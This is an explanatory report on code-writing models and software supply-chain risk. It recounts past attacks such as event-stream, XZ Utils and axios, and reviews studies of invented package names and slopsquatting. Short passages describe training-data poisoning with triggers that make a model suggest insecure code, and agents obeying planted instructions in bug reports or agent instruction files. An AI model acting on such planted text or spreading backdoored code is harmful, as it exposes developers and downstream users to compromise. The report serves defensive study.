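# Could code-writing models become a channel for software supply-chain compromise?

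## How do code-writing models fit into the software supply chain?

A program's software supply chain consists of the components that other people wrote, the tools that turn source code into a finished product, and the services that distribute it to users. The Linux Foundation estimated in 2022 that open-source components, whose source code anyone may read and reuse, make up 70–90% of a typical codebase. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker tampers with a component or tool and so reaches everyone who relies on it, without breaking into each victim separately.

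Code models are language models that write or complete code. Many now work as coding agents, which can also run commands, edit files and install outside components by themselves. A code model therefore writes part of a program and often chooses the components for the rest.

### From request to release

Suppose a developer asks a code model for a small tool that shrinks photographs. The model writes about a page of JavaScript, which imports a package to compress the images. A package is a published bundle of reusable code that a program can install by name. Public services called registries host these packages; JavaScript developers mostly use npm and Python developers PyPI. Anyone can publish there, and an unused name generally goes to whoever claims it first. The model chooses a package by writing its name in the code, and every later step depends on that name being the right one.

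The package is now a dependency of the photo tool, which means the tool needs it to run. The package will usually have dependencies too, and those may have more. These indirect ones are called transitive dependencies. A program called a package manager fetches them all from the registry, and in JavaScript the usual command for this is "npm install". A developer who accepted one name from the model may end up with dozens of packages by people they have never heard of.

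Installing a package can itself run code, because the package may carry install scripts, small programs that run on the developer's machine during installation. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling parts of a package for that machine, and GitHub, the code-hosting company that also runs npm, says several popular packages rely on them. Attackers like them because a script can steal passwords and access keys immediately, whereas hostile code elsewhere in the package runs only when someone uses the program. For years, "npm install" automatically ran the scripts of every transitive dependency. GitHub called this the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026).

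That default changed with npm v12. GitHub announced the change in June in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) and released the new version in July, according to its *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). npm now skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project has explicitly allowed them, and it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. A developer can still approve a harmful script, though, and the ordinary code in a package still runs whenever the program calls it.

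A project often states its dependencies loosely, for instance as any release in the version 4 series. The package manager therefore writes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package it fetched, including transitive dependencies, so that later installations on other machines can use the same versions. A lockfile protects the project from bad versions released later, but if the developer has already picked a bad package, installations that follow the lockfile will include it too.

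The developer then saves the work as a commit and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project's repository, where a colleague can review it. After the merge, an automated build pipeline fetches the dependencies again, runs tests and turns the source code into a released package. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for such pipelines, ran 45.4 billion jobs in the year to 30 September 2026, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Pipelines often hold the credentials for publishing packages, which makes them worth attacking. Provenance, a record of which source, builder and steps produced a piece of software, covers the build stage.

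Finally, the developer publishes the photo tool to the registry. Users install it by name, just as the developer installed the image package, and other programmers may make it a dependency of their own work. The code the model wrote for the developer is then part of their supply chains too.

### Accidental flaws and deliberate compromise

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone meant it to be there. The photo tool might, by mistake, pass file names to the operating system without checking them, so that a picture with a specially chosen name makes the computer run a command. A compromise is a deliberate act, such as slipping hostile code into a package or taking over a maintainer's account. Hostile code can do damage as soon as it runs, while an accidental flaw does none until an attacker finds it and can reach it.

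While one person runs the tool on their own holiday pictures, the file-name flaw is a small problem that affects only them. It becomes a supply-chain problem when other people reuse the flawed code. If a thousand websites build the tool into their upload pages, strangers can send it pictures, and every site has the same flaw, often without its owner knowing that the tool is there. The 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging package, reached many companies through this kind of reuse.

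A backdoor is a deliberately hidden flaw or behaviour that someone can later use. It may look exactly like an honest mistake, so a reviewer who finds an unchecked file name usually cannot tell whether it was deliberate. It is even harder to tell when a model wrote the code, because the person who accepted it may not know why it was written that way.

### Where a model can let harm in

A code model sometimes refers to a package that does not exist in the registry, an error that researchers call package hallucination. This happens without an attacker, and if nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the developer looks for something else. The error leads to a compromise only if an attacker has registered the invented name, a tactic called slopsquatting, so that the same command fetches the attacker's code. A model may also name a real but outdated package with a known flaw.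 This error also happens without an attacker, but somebody could then exploit the flaw.

A second way in is through the model's training data, which an attacker has to tamper with much earlier, before the training run. Models learn to program largely from public code, and anyone can publish code. In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds material to that data to change how the model behaves, for instance so that it suggests an insecure setting whenever a request contains a trigger (a certain word, topic or context). The attacker cannot be sure that the model's developer will collect the planted material, and has little control over whose requests will contain the trigger. If the attack works, though, it could expose all the model's users to the flaw. Public code also contains many ordinary mistakes, which a model can learn without any attacker.

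A model can also write insecure code without anyone tampering with it. Like human programmers, it can leave out a check or choose a weak encryption method. An attacker gets involved only later, by exploiting the flaw. How far the harm spreads depends on how much of the flawed code gets past review and into software that others reuse.

While it works, an agent also reads project files, documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of its tools. Its user's instructions are text too, so the model can treat a stranger's sentence in a bug report as an instruction from the user. To exploit this, an attacker has to write something the agent will read or offer a tool it will use. Outdated documentation can also mislead an agent without any attacker, though the result is more likely to be a bug than a theft.

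Some of that text is written specifically to steer agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) checked 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, for two kinds of instruction file that agents read, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. It analysed 5,998 sets of these instructions, so roughly a quarter of the repositories have them. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that, among new projects with such files, 21% had more than 1,000 lines of them and 35% had changed them in more than 20 commits. Nearly all of this is presumably harmless advice about style and testing. But anyone who can change such a file can influence the code that agents then write for the project, and a reviewer may read a page of instructions less carefully than a page of code.

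### How much software now passes through models

The largest count comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report on activity on its platform. In September 2026, more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) puts that at 110 million pull requests in the month, about six times as many as in March. The figure counts first drafts, not lines of code, so people may have rewritten or rejected much of what the agents proposed. It is also a minimum, Rojas notes, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

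Agents seem to have increased the number of changes more than they replaced human work. GitHub's figures imply roughly 90 million pull requests without a detected agent in March and perhaps as many as 165 million in September, though undetected agents may account for some of the rise. Agent-started changes also tend to take more work to review, since 87% of them touched several files, compared with 79% of the others.

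Outside counts of agent use are lower than GitHub's. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found a visible agent mark on 17.8% of them as of 1 December. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, and its staff may be able to detect agents that leave no public mark, which could explain much of the gap. Marks are also an unreliable measure of agent use. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits show the use of Anthropic's Claude Code, while a count based on commits misses essentially every project that uses OpenAI's Codex.

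Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 72–76% of 12,794 GitHub projects that began after late August 2025, and in 26–33% of about 128,000 older ones. *Agentic Much?* (2026), the same team's first count of older projects, found them in 16–23%. The older group probably matters more for supply chains, since most widely used packages have been around for years, while many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents. Among the older projects, agent files were more common in the busiest ones, appearing in 31% of the tenth with the most pull requests, compared with 8% of the tenth with the fewest.

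Developer surveys agree that the use of coding agents is growing but disagree on how common it is. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such agents, though it weighted its sample by region, employment and familiarity with its own products. *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, put daily use at 37% in April, up from 14% in 2025. Its respondents included students and academics, but daily use was only 40% even among developers. A few months of fast growth may explain part of the difference between the surveys, and who chose to respond probably explains some of the rest.

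The share of code that models write is harder to measure. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* reports that developers at more than 500 organisations estimated in early 2026 that AI had written about 30% of the code they merged. These are the developers' own guesses, but they cover ordinary companies. Figures from technology firms are much higher. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google puts the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, with all of it subject to review by its developers. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said in January that he had written no code himself for more than two months.

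Such figures depend on what is counted. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive and concluded that the 90% figure was true for a minority of teams, while the company-wide average for merged code was then closer to 50%.

Much of this work also goes through very few products. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the 225.8 million commits and pull requests that Amplifying could attribute to an agent, though that share is partly due to how consistently it signs its commits. JetBrains found more even usage, with 39% of professional developers using Claude Code at work, 21% GitHub Copilot and 16% Codex. On either measure, usage is concentrated enough that a package name one popular model tends to invent, or an insecure coding pattern it has learned, could appear in many unrelated projects at about the same time.

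## How did earlier supply-chain attacks work?

Attackers were compromising software supply chains well before code models became common. The six cases below, from 2018 to 2026, are among the best documented. Five caused harm or came close to it, and the other was an authorised test that exposed a weakness in how companies fetch packages.

### event-stream (2018)

event-stream is an npm package that helps JavaScript programs handle data arriving in a continuous flow. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it, as Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (2022). Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages. In August or early September, a stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to take over some of the upkeep. Tarr accepted and gave the newcomer full publishing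 rights.

right9ctrl started with a few harmless improvements. On 9 September the newcomer made event-stream depend on a small package called flatmap-stream, which supplied a feature that Tarr had said in 2015 he would welcome. The hostile code came on 5 October, in a new version of flatmap-stream. event-stream accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions, and many projects accepted a range of event-stream versions, so package managers fetched the new code without any developer choosing it. Those developers trusted a package that had been stable for years, and most had probably never heard of right9ctrl.

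Almost no one who installed the event-stream package was a target. The attacker had encrypted the hostile code so that it would run only as part of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. When Copay's developers built a release, the code altered the app to steal the keys of customers who held more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, a related currency. The developers at first believed that no public release contained the code, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 did, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*.

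The attacker had used an outdated encryption function, which made a popular development tool print a warning. A user reported the warning on 29 October, and on 20 November another user, Ayrton Sparling, recognised the code behind it as a probable attack. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November. The security company Snyk says the attack went undetected for two and a half months, apparently counting from the day right9ctrl added the dependency, but the hostile code was public for about seven weeks.

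### SolarWinds (2020)

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers broke into the company's network in 2019 and later planted a program on the server that built Orion. Whenever a build began, this program swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor and put the original back afterwards, so a SolarWinds developer who read the source code would have found nothing wrong.

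SolarWinds then signed the finished product with its genuine certificate. A valid signature shows that a file comes from the company and hasn't been changed since it was signed, and both were true of the product with the backdoor in it. From March 2020 the company sent out the backdoor through its normal update service, and customers who installed the update were following the standard advice to keep their software up to date.

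Up to 18,000 customers installed an affected version, but the White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had used the backdoor to get further into the networks of only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Two months later, the US government attributed the operation to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the attack while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. It had begun investigating after staff noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar device to an employee's account. The investigators traced the break-in to an Orion update and published their findings on 13 December 2020, about nine months after the first affected updates went out.

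### Dependency confusion (2021)

Many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry (Schneier on Security, *Dependency Confusion*, 2021). Their package managers can often access the public registry too. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an outsider could displace a company's internal package by publishing one with the same name on the public registry. With one common setting, Python's package manager looked in both registries and installed whichever package had the higher version number (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2021).

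Birsan used a technique he called dependency confusion. He collected internal package names that companies had accidentally revealed in public code and published test packages under those names. The companies' tools accepted any package with the right name, so he did not have to steal a password or win over a maintainer. The test packages only reported back when somebody's machine ran them.

Reports came back from more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. More than three quarters came from companies using npm packages, but Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* quotes Birsan's warning that other languages may be no safer. He had found internal package names for Ruby, another programming language, at only eight organisations, and four of them were vulnerable. The companies he tested had authorised such research and paid him more than $130,000 in rewards.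 Nobody knows how many others had the same weakness, or whether a real attacker had used it before him.

Organisations had to fix the problem one repository or build at a time, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in an industry catalogue of supply-chain attacks. Some also reserved their internal names on the public registry before anyone else could. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for build security, calls this workaround fragile because organisations have to keep the public and private lists of names in sync.

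Typosquatting, an older trick, also depends on names. The attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for developers to make that typo. In 2017, somebody published crossenv on npm, a name that differs by one hyphen from the widely used cross-env. The package stole settings and passwords from machines that installed it. In dependency confusion, the developer types the right name, but the tool fetches the wrong package.

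### XZ Utils (2024)

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone for years and called it "an unpaid hobby project". *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to trace how someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining control of it. Tan's first contribution, in October 2021, was harmless. In 2022 other people, whose email addresses appear almost nowhere else, began complaining that the project was moving too slowly and pressing Collin to bring in a new maintainer. These people were probably invented for the purpose. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly, and Tan first published a release in March 2023.

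Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. Tan hid most of it in files that looked like test data for the compression tools. The project had always had some files like these, and they are not readable text, so reviewers had little reason to examine them. The part that activated the backdoor was in a build script that Tan added only to the release archive, which Linux distributions download and build from, so anyone checking the public repository would not have found it.

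Several distributions had modified OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, in a way that made it load part of XZ Utils, which is otherwise unrelated to logins. On those systems the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in. The distributions trusted releases from the project's official maintainers, and Tan was one by then.

Very few people outside testing were exposed, because the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release systems, as Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). These systems included test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major distributions. In the last days before the discovery, Tan tried to spread the newest release further by asking Ubuntu to adopt it, and an apparent helper asked Debian to do the same.

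Andres Freund, a software developer who describes himself as "not a security researcher", found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian systems were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor instead of the usual 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He alerted the distributions privately on 28 March, nearly five weeks after the first affected release, and told the public the next day.

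Developers of systemd, the component that connected OpenSSH to XZ on those systems, were already planning a change that would probably have defeated the backdoor. The timeline cites security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that this plan led Tan to speed up the attack. If so, haste may explain some of the errors that gave it away.

### Shai-Hulud (2025)

In September 2025 npm maintainers received fake emails asking them to update their two-factor login, which requires a code as well as a password. One maintainer, Josh Junon, was fooled on 8 September. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers used his account to infect at least 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week, with code that redirected cryptocurrency payments. Aikido, a Belgian security firm that scans new releases, noticed the code and alerted Junon, and the clean-up began within hours.

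Six days later a more ambitious attack began, using a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials, including npm tokens, which let a program publish packages in a maintainer's name. If it found an npm token, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages the token could publish and released new versions of them. Developers who installed those versions could then spread the worm in the same way. The worm also posted the stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them.

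The attack abused trust in established maintainers, because npm treated a valid token as proof that the maintainer had approved a release. It is less certain how the attackers got the first credentials. VentureBeat says they began by phishing a single maintainer, while GitHub refers only to compromised maintainer accounts.

Krebs on Security (2025) dates the first infected package to 17:58 UTC on 14 September. GitHub was notified that same day, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), which does not name the source. At least 187 packages were known to be infected on 16 September and more than 500 a week later, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. At least 25 belonged to the security company CrowdStrike, which said its main product did not use them. GitHub removed the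 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The number of machines that installed the infected packages is unknown.

A second wave followed in November, and security companies warned of it on 24 November. According to GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), this version looked for more kinds of credentials, behaved differently in build pipelines, and could destroy data. It infected packages from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman, along with hundreds of supporting packages, according to BeyondMachines. GitHub also warned that attackers can save stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later, so removing the infected packages does not end the danger.

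Similar attacks continued in 2026. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that one in June compromised at least 32 packages that the Linux company Red Hat publishes for its cloud services. Copycats have made it harder to tell who is behind each attack.

### axios (2026)

axios is the most popular JavaScript package for sending requests over the web, with more than 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of it from the account of its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman.

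The attacker had spent about two weeks deceiving Saayman. According to his own account, relayed to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles, and then to a video meeting that seemed to have several participants. During the meeting, a message said that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed was a remote access trojan, a program that lets someone else control a machine. It gave the attacker his npm credentials even though he had two-factor login switched on.

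The attacker added one dependency to axios without changing its code. The dependency, plain-crypto-js, was named to resemble the legitimate package crypto-js. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, calls this typosquatting, though the attack didn't depend on anyone mistyping a name. The name was meant to reassure anyone who glanced at the list of dependencies. axios never used the package, but npm installed it anyway. At that time npm still ran install scripts by default, and the package's script downloaded a remote access trojan.

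axios's normal releases came with a provenance record. Version 1.14.0, the last good one, came through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release directly from a project's approved build pipeline, without a stored password or token. The attacker published 1.14.1 straight from Saayman's account, so it had no such record. Anyone who compared the two versions could have seen the difference, but checking was optional, VentureBeat points out, and npm accepted the release. The older 0.x series of axios still relied on a long-lived token.

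In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attribute the axios attack to UNC1069, Google's label for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. They base this on the trojan, an updated version of one the group had used before, and on overlaps with servers and network connections from its earlier operations. This evidence is fairly strong, though it comes from one company's tracking of the group. Unit 42 lists axios among the self-spreading attacks, but neither Larsen and colleagues nor Tafani-Dereeper describes any self-spreading code in it.

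The malicious versions were available for about three hours. About 174,000 npm packages depend on axios, which is present in roughly 80% of cloud and code environments, according to the security company Wiz's *Axios NPM Distribution Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*. Those figures describe potential exposure. At the usual rate, axios would be downloaded nearly two million times in three hours, but many of those downloads would have been older versions specified by lockfiles. The attacker's mistakes further reduced the damage. On Windows, the trojan installed itself but never started its remote control. On Linux, in the kind of isolated environment that build pipelines often use, it crashed after sending off lists of files.

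Even so, some of the victims were important. OpenAI found that an automated process it uses to sign its macOS apps had downloaded and run the malicious version. The process had access to a signing certificate that a thief could have used to pass off a fake app as OpenAI's.

Security company Socket's automated scanner detected the compromise within about six minutes, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. Removal took much longer. People reported the problem on the project's GitHub page from about 01:00 UTC, roughly 40 minutes after the first malicious release, but the attacker used Saayman's account to delete their reports. Another axios maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account and could not lock it out, so they contacted npm directly. npm removed the malicious versions at about 03:15. The attacker had also changed the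 email address on Saayman's npm account. Since June, GitHub has blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after such a change.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Way in | Trust abused | Exposure | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | A volunteer gained publishing rights | An established package | About 2 million downloads a week; one wallet app targeted | Users followed up an odd warning, after about 7 weeks |
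| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build server | The vendor's signed updates | Up to 18,000 customers; about 100 companies and 9 agencies attacked further | A customer investigated its own break-in, after about 9 months |
| Dependency confusion, 2021 | Internal names on public registries | A package name | More than 35 companies in an authorised test | The researcher reported it himself |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A maintainer role earned over two years | An official release | Mostly pre-release Linux systems | A developer noticed slow logins, after about 5 weeks |
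| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Stolen publishing credentials | Maintainers' accounts | More than 500 packages in September, hundreds in November | Somebody warned GitHub on the first day |
| axios, 2026 | The lead maintainer's computer | The maintainer's account | More than 100 million downloads a week; malicious for 3 hours | An outside scanner, within minutes |

Attackers mostly exploited existing trust. SolarWinds' customers trusted its signature, and npm users trusted accounts that had been reliable for years. Jia Tan had to earn Collin's trust from scratch, but becoming a maintainer also brought the trust that Linux distributions already placed in XZ. Dependency confusion fits this pattern less well, since nobody had any reason to trust Birsan or his code. The companies' tools installed his packages simply because they had the right names.

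In most of the cases, one entry point also reached many users. Shai-Hulud is the clearest example, since each stolen token could give access to another 20 packages. Dependency confusion is again the exception, because Birsan needed a separate name for each company's internal package. However, reaching many users did not always mean harming many. The event-stream attacker reached thousands of projects but was targeting one app, and the SolarWinds attackers followed up on less than 1% of the customers who had installed their backdoor. Download figures therefore tend to overstate the damage, although the same access would have allowed much more of it.

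Outsiders played a large part in discovering these attacks. Users exposed event-stream, a customer exposed SolarWinds, a developer from another project exposed XZ, and a security company's scanner caught axios. Luck mattered most for event-stream and XZ. A more careful choice of encryption function might have kept event-stream hidden for much longer, as might faster code in the case of XZ. Luck mattered less for axios, because several companies now scan new npm releases as they appear. The two npm attacks of 2025 and 2026 were also easier to notice because their code acted as soon as someone installed it, while the code in event-stream and SolarWinds stayed inactive until certain conditions were met. This list includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably makes discovery look quicker and more reliable than it is.

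## How often do models invent package names, and why?

Like dependency confusion, slopsquatting works because tools install whatever package has the requested name, in this case a name a model invented. Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, coined the word, according to Park's *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro. It combines "typosquatting" with "slop", slang for careless AI output. The tactic is worth an attacker's time only if models invent names fairly often and repeat them.

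### Ways of counting

A hallucination rate can be a share of package mentions or of generations (complete answers). Suppose a model answers 100 requests and mentions 80 packages in total. Four of those don't exist, and they appear in three of the answers. The rate is then 5% of mentions but 3% of generations. A developer can use the first figure to judge how far to distrust a package name, while the second is how often a request produces at least one invented name. The rate by generation can be the higher of the two when a model names many packages per answer, but the rate by mention will be higher when most of its code uses no outside packages.

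Researchers also have to decide what counts as invented. Checking names against today's registry misses any that somebody registered after the model made them up. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) therefore also counts a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended. A registry check can also wrongly flag Python's built-in modules, such as "math", which no registry lists because nobody needs to install them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that counting such modules as inventions raised the measured rate of invented packages in Python by 2.8 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on how the models were run.

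### The 2024 baseline

Most later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), a study that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 and covers models from 2023 and early 2024. The study tested 16 models on programming requests in Python, and 14 of them in JavaScript as well. About half the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples.

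Code alone doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, so the researchers collected package names in three ways. They looked for install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code required. Finally, they repeated the original request and asked which packages would help with it. They checked every name against the contents of PyPI and npm on 10 January 2024.

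The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, which were all versions of OpenAI's GPT, and 21.7% for the open-source ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, at 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, at 26.12% and 35.71%. The true rates may be slightly higher, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

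Measured rates of invented package names depend heavily on the questions asked. An earlier test by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues found Python rates of 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models.

### Why repetition matters

An attacker has to register an invented name before a victim's model produces it, so the registration is useful only if the name recurs. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had led to an invented name and sent each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Most invented names therefore either recur consistently or don't recur at all, and anyone can find out which by repeating the request a few times.

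The test repeated each request word for word, which real users seldom do, so it doesn't show how often a name would recur if the request were reworded. In their main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness in a model's choice of words. If the repetition test used the same setting, names would recur more often than in ordinary use, where the temperature is usually much higher.

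In 81% of cases, an invented package name came from only one of the 16 models, even though several models belonged to the same family and had presumably learned from much the same text. This suggests that an attacker who wanted to reach users of many models would have needed many names.

### Five models from 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) sent the same requests to five newer models in late April 2026 and collected 199,840 generations. The first four columns of figures below give hallucination rates, and the last gives the share of requests that produced no usable code.

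| Model | Of all mentions | Of all generations | Of Python mentions | Of JavaScript mentions | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

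GPT-5.4-mini invents package names at the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest rate per generation. Much of the difference comes from its refusals, which count as generations but contain no packages.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models that anyone can download and run, invents package names at a rate in the same range as the others. In 2024, the open models were about four times as likely as the commercial ones to invent a name.

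All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 of them for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names that Churilov found, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker who registered one of these 104 names could therefore reach users of all five models.

### What the November correction changed

News articles still repeat two figures from earlier versions of this study, a range of 4.62–6.10% and a list of 127 shared names. Churilov withdrew both in November 2026.

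The earlier versions compared names with lists of packages from 2025. For the new version, Churilov checked each name against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. When a package existed, he looked up when it had first appeared, and still counted the name as invented if the package was newer than the model's answer.

The revision removed about a fifth of the mentions that had counted as invented (1,592 of 7,955). Only 299 of those removed belonged to packages that had existed all along. The largest group, 906 mentions, came from correct lines of Python. A Python program often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it. For example, the image-processing package opencv-python is imported as "cv2". The earlier versions had treated such import names as package names and reported them as missing. Another 305 mentions were strings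 that the registries would not accept as names, so no attacker could have claimed them.

The stored data also gave 139 shared names by the old method, not 127. The revision removed 35 names, 26 of which had come only from correct import statements.

Some errors remain in both directions. The table Churilov used to match import names with packages covers about 1,157 common cases, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. But he looked only for basic pip and npm install commands, and checked only the first package in each pip command. Models also write dependencies in other forms, which he did not count.

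### Have models improved since 2024?

The 2026 range for commercial models lies at or just below the 2024 average of 5.2%, but the figures are not directly comparable because the two studies collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues asked models to list packages and got nearly four names per code sample. Churilov took names only from the models' answers and got fewer than one per generation.

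Asking a model for a list of packages probably makes it invent names more often. One of the instructions that Spracklen and colleagues used required the reply to begin with a package name, even though some of the Stack Overflow questions needed no package. Nearly all their models invented names more often on Stack Overflow questions than on requests written from package descriptions. Churilov's models, which were under no such pressure to name a package, all did so less often on the Stack Overflow questions. The effect seems small for the GPT models in Python, however. GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.77% of the package names in its install commands, close to its overall rate of 3.59%, though the first figure is based on only 1,381 mentions.

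In Python, the 2026 models invent package names at rates of 4.38% to 5.95%, compared with 3.59% to 5.76% for the three GPT models of 2024, so there is no sign of improvement. In JavaScript, the 2026 rates are 1.67% to 2.93%, compared with 4.00% to 8.65% in 2024. A drop that large is hard to attribute to differences in method alone, because the Python rates barely changed.

Other features of the replication could have made the new models look better or worse than they are. The requests have been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which Churilov expects would lower their rates of invented names. To save money, he ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting. It also answered only some of the requests, and those may not be typical of the whole set. None of the five models could search the web or a package registry, so the results describe what models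 produce from memory, while many developers now use tools that can search.

### Smaller models and leading questions

Small open models, which people can run on their own machines, still do much worse. Djire and colleagues asked eight models with one to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for package lists in four programming languages. Excluding built-in modules, between 16.1% and 47.9% of the names did not exist, depending on the model. For the worst model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the rate was 47.9% of all mentions but averaged only 30.0% across requests, because its longest lists contained the most invented names.

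Larger models usually invent package names less often, but not always. In each of three model families that Djire and colleagues tested, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than the smaller model's. Krishna and colleagues also found that rates generally fell with size across 11 models, but in their Python tests the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a rate of 5.49% and the 70-billion version 25.93%. In Churilov's study, Haiku had a lower rate than the larger Sonnet, for reasons he could not identify.

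*Importing Phantoms* reports that the share of responses with at least one invented package ranges from 0.22% to 46.15%, depending on the model and the language. The average is 14.7% for JavaScript, 23.1% for Python and 24.7% for Rust. But the study used only 13 programming tasks, some of them about obscure or fictional systems for which no suitable package may exist. The researchers also took names from import statements and describe no step for matching these to package names, so some of the Python code they counted as containing invented packages may be correct. Their figures are better for comparing models on difficult tasks than for estimating how often models invent packages in everyday work.

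The wording of a request clearly affects how often models invent package names. Krishna and colleagues found that models did so almost twice as often when the request mentioned something that didn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on twelve requests that each named a nonexistent npm package, and for ten of those requests, at least 16 models hallucinated. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found a similar contrast with a small Llama model. Their system gave up on 0–10% of routine requests and 40–73% of requests written as bait, because the code kept containing suspect names. Those percentages overstate the problem, since half of the names their detector flagged were real PyPI packages with sparse records. Still, a developer who half-remembers a package's name could easily ask for a nonexistent one by accident.

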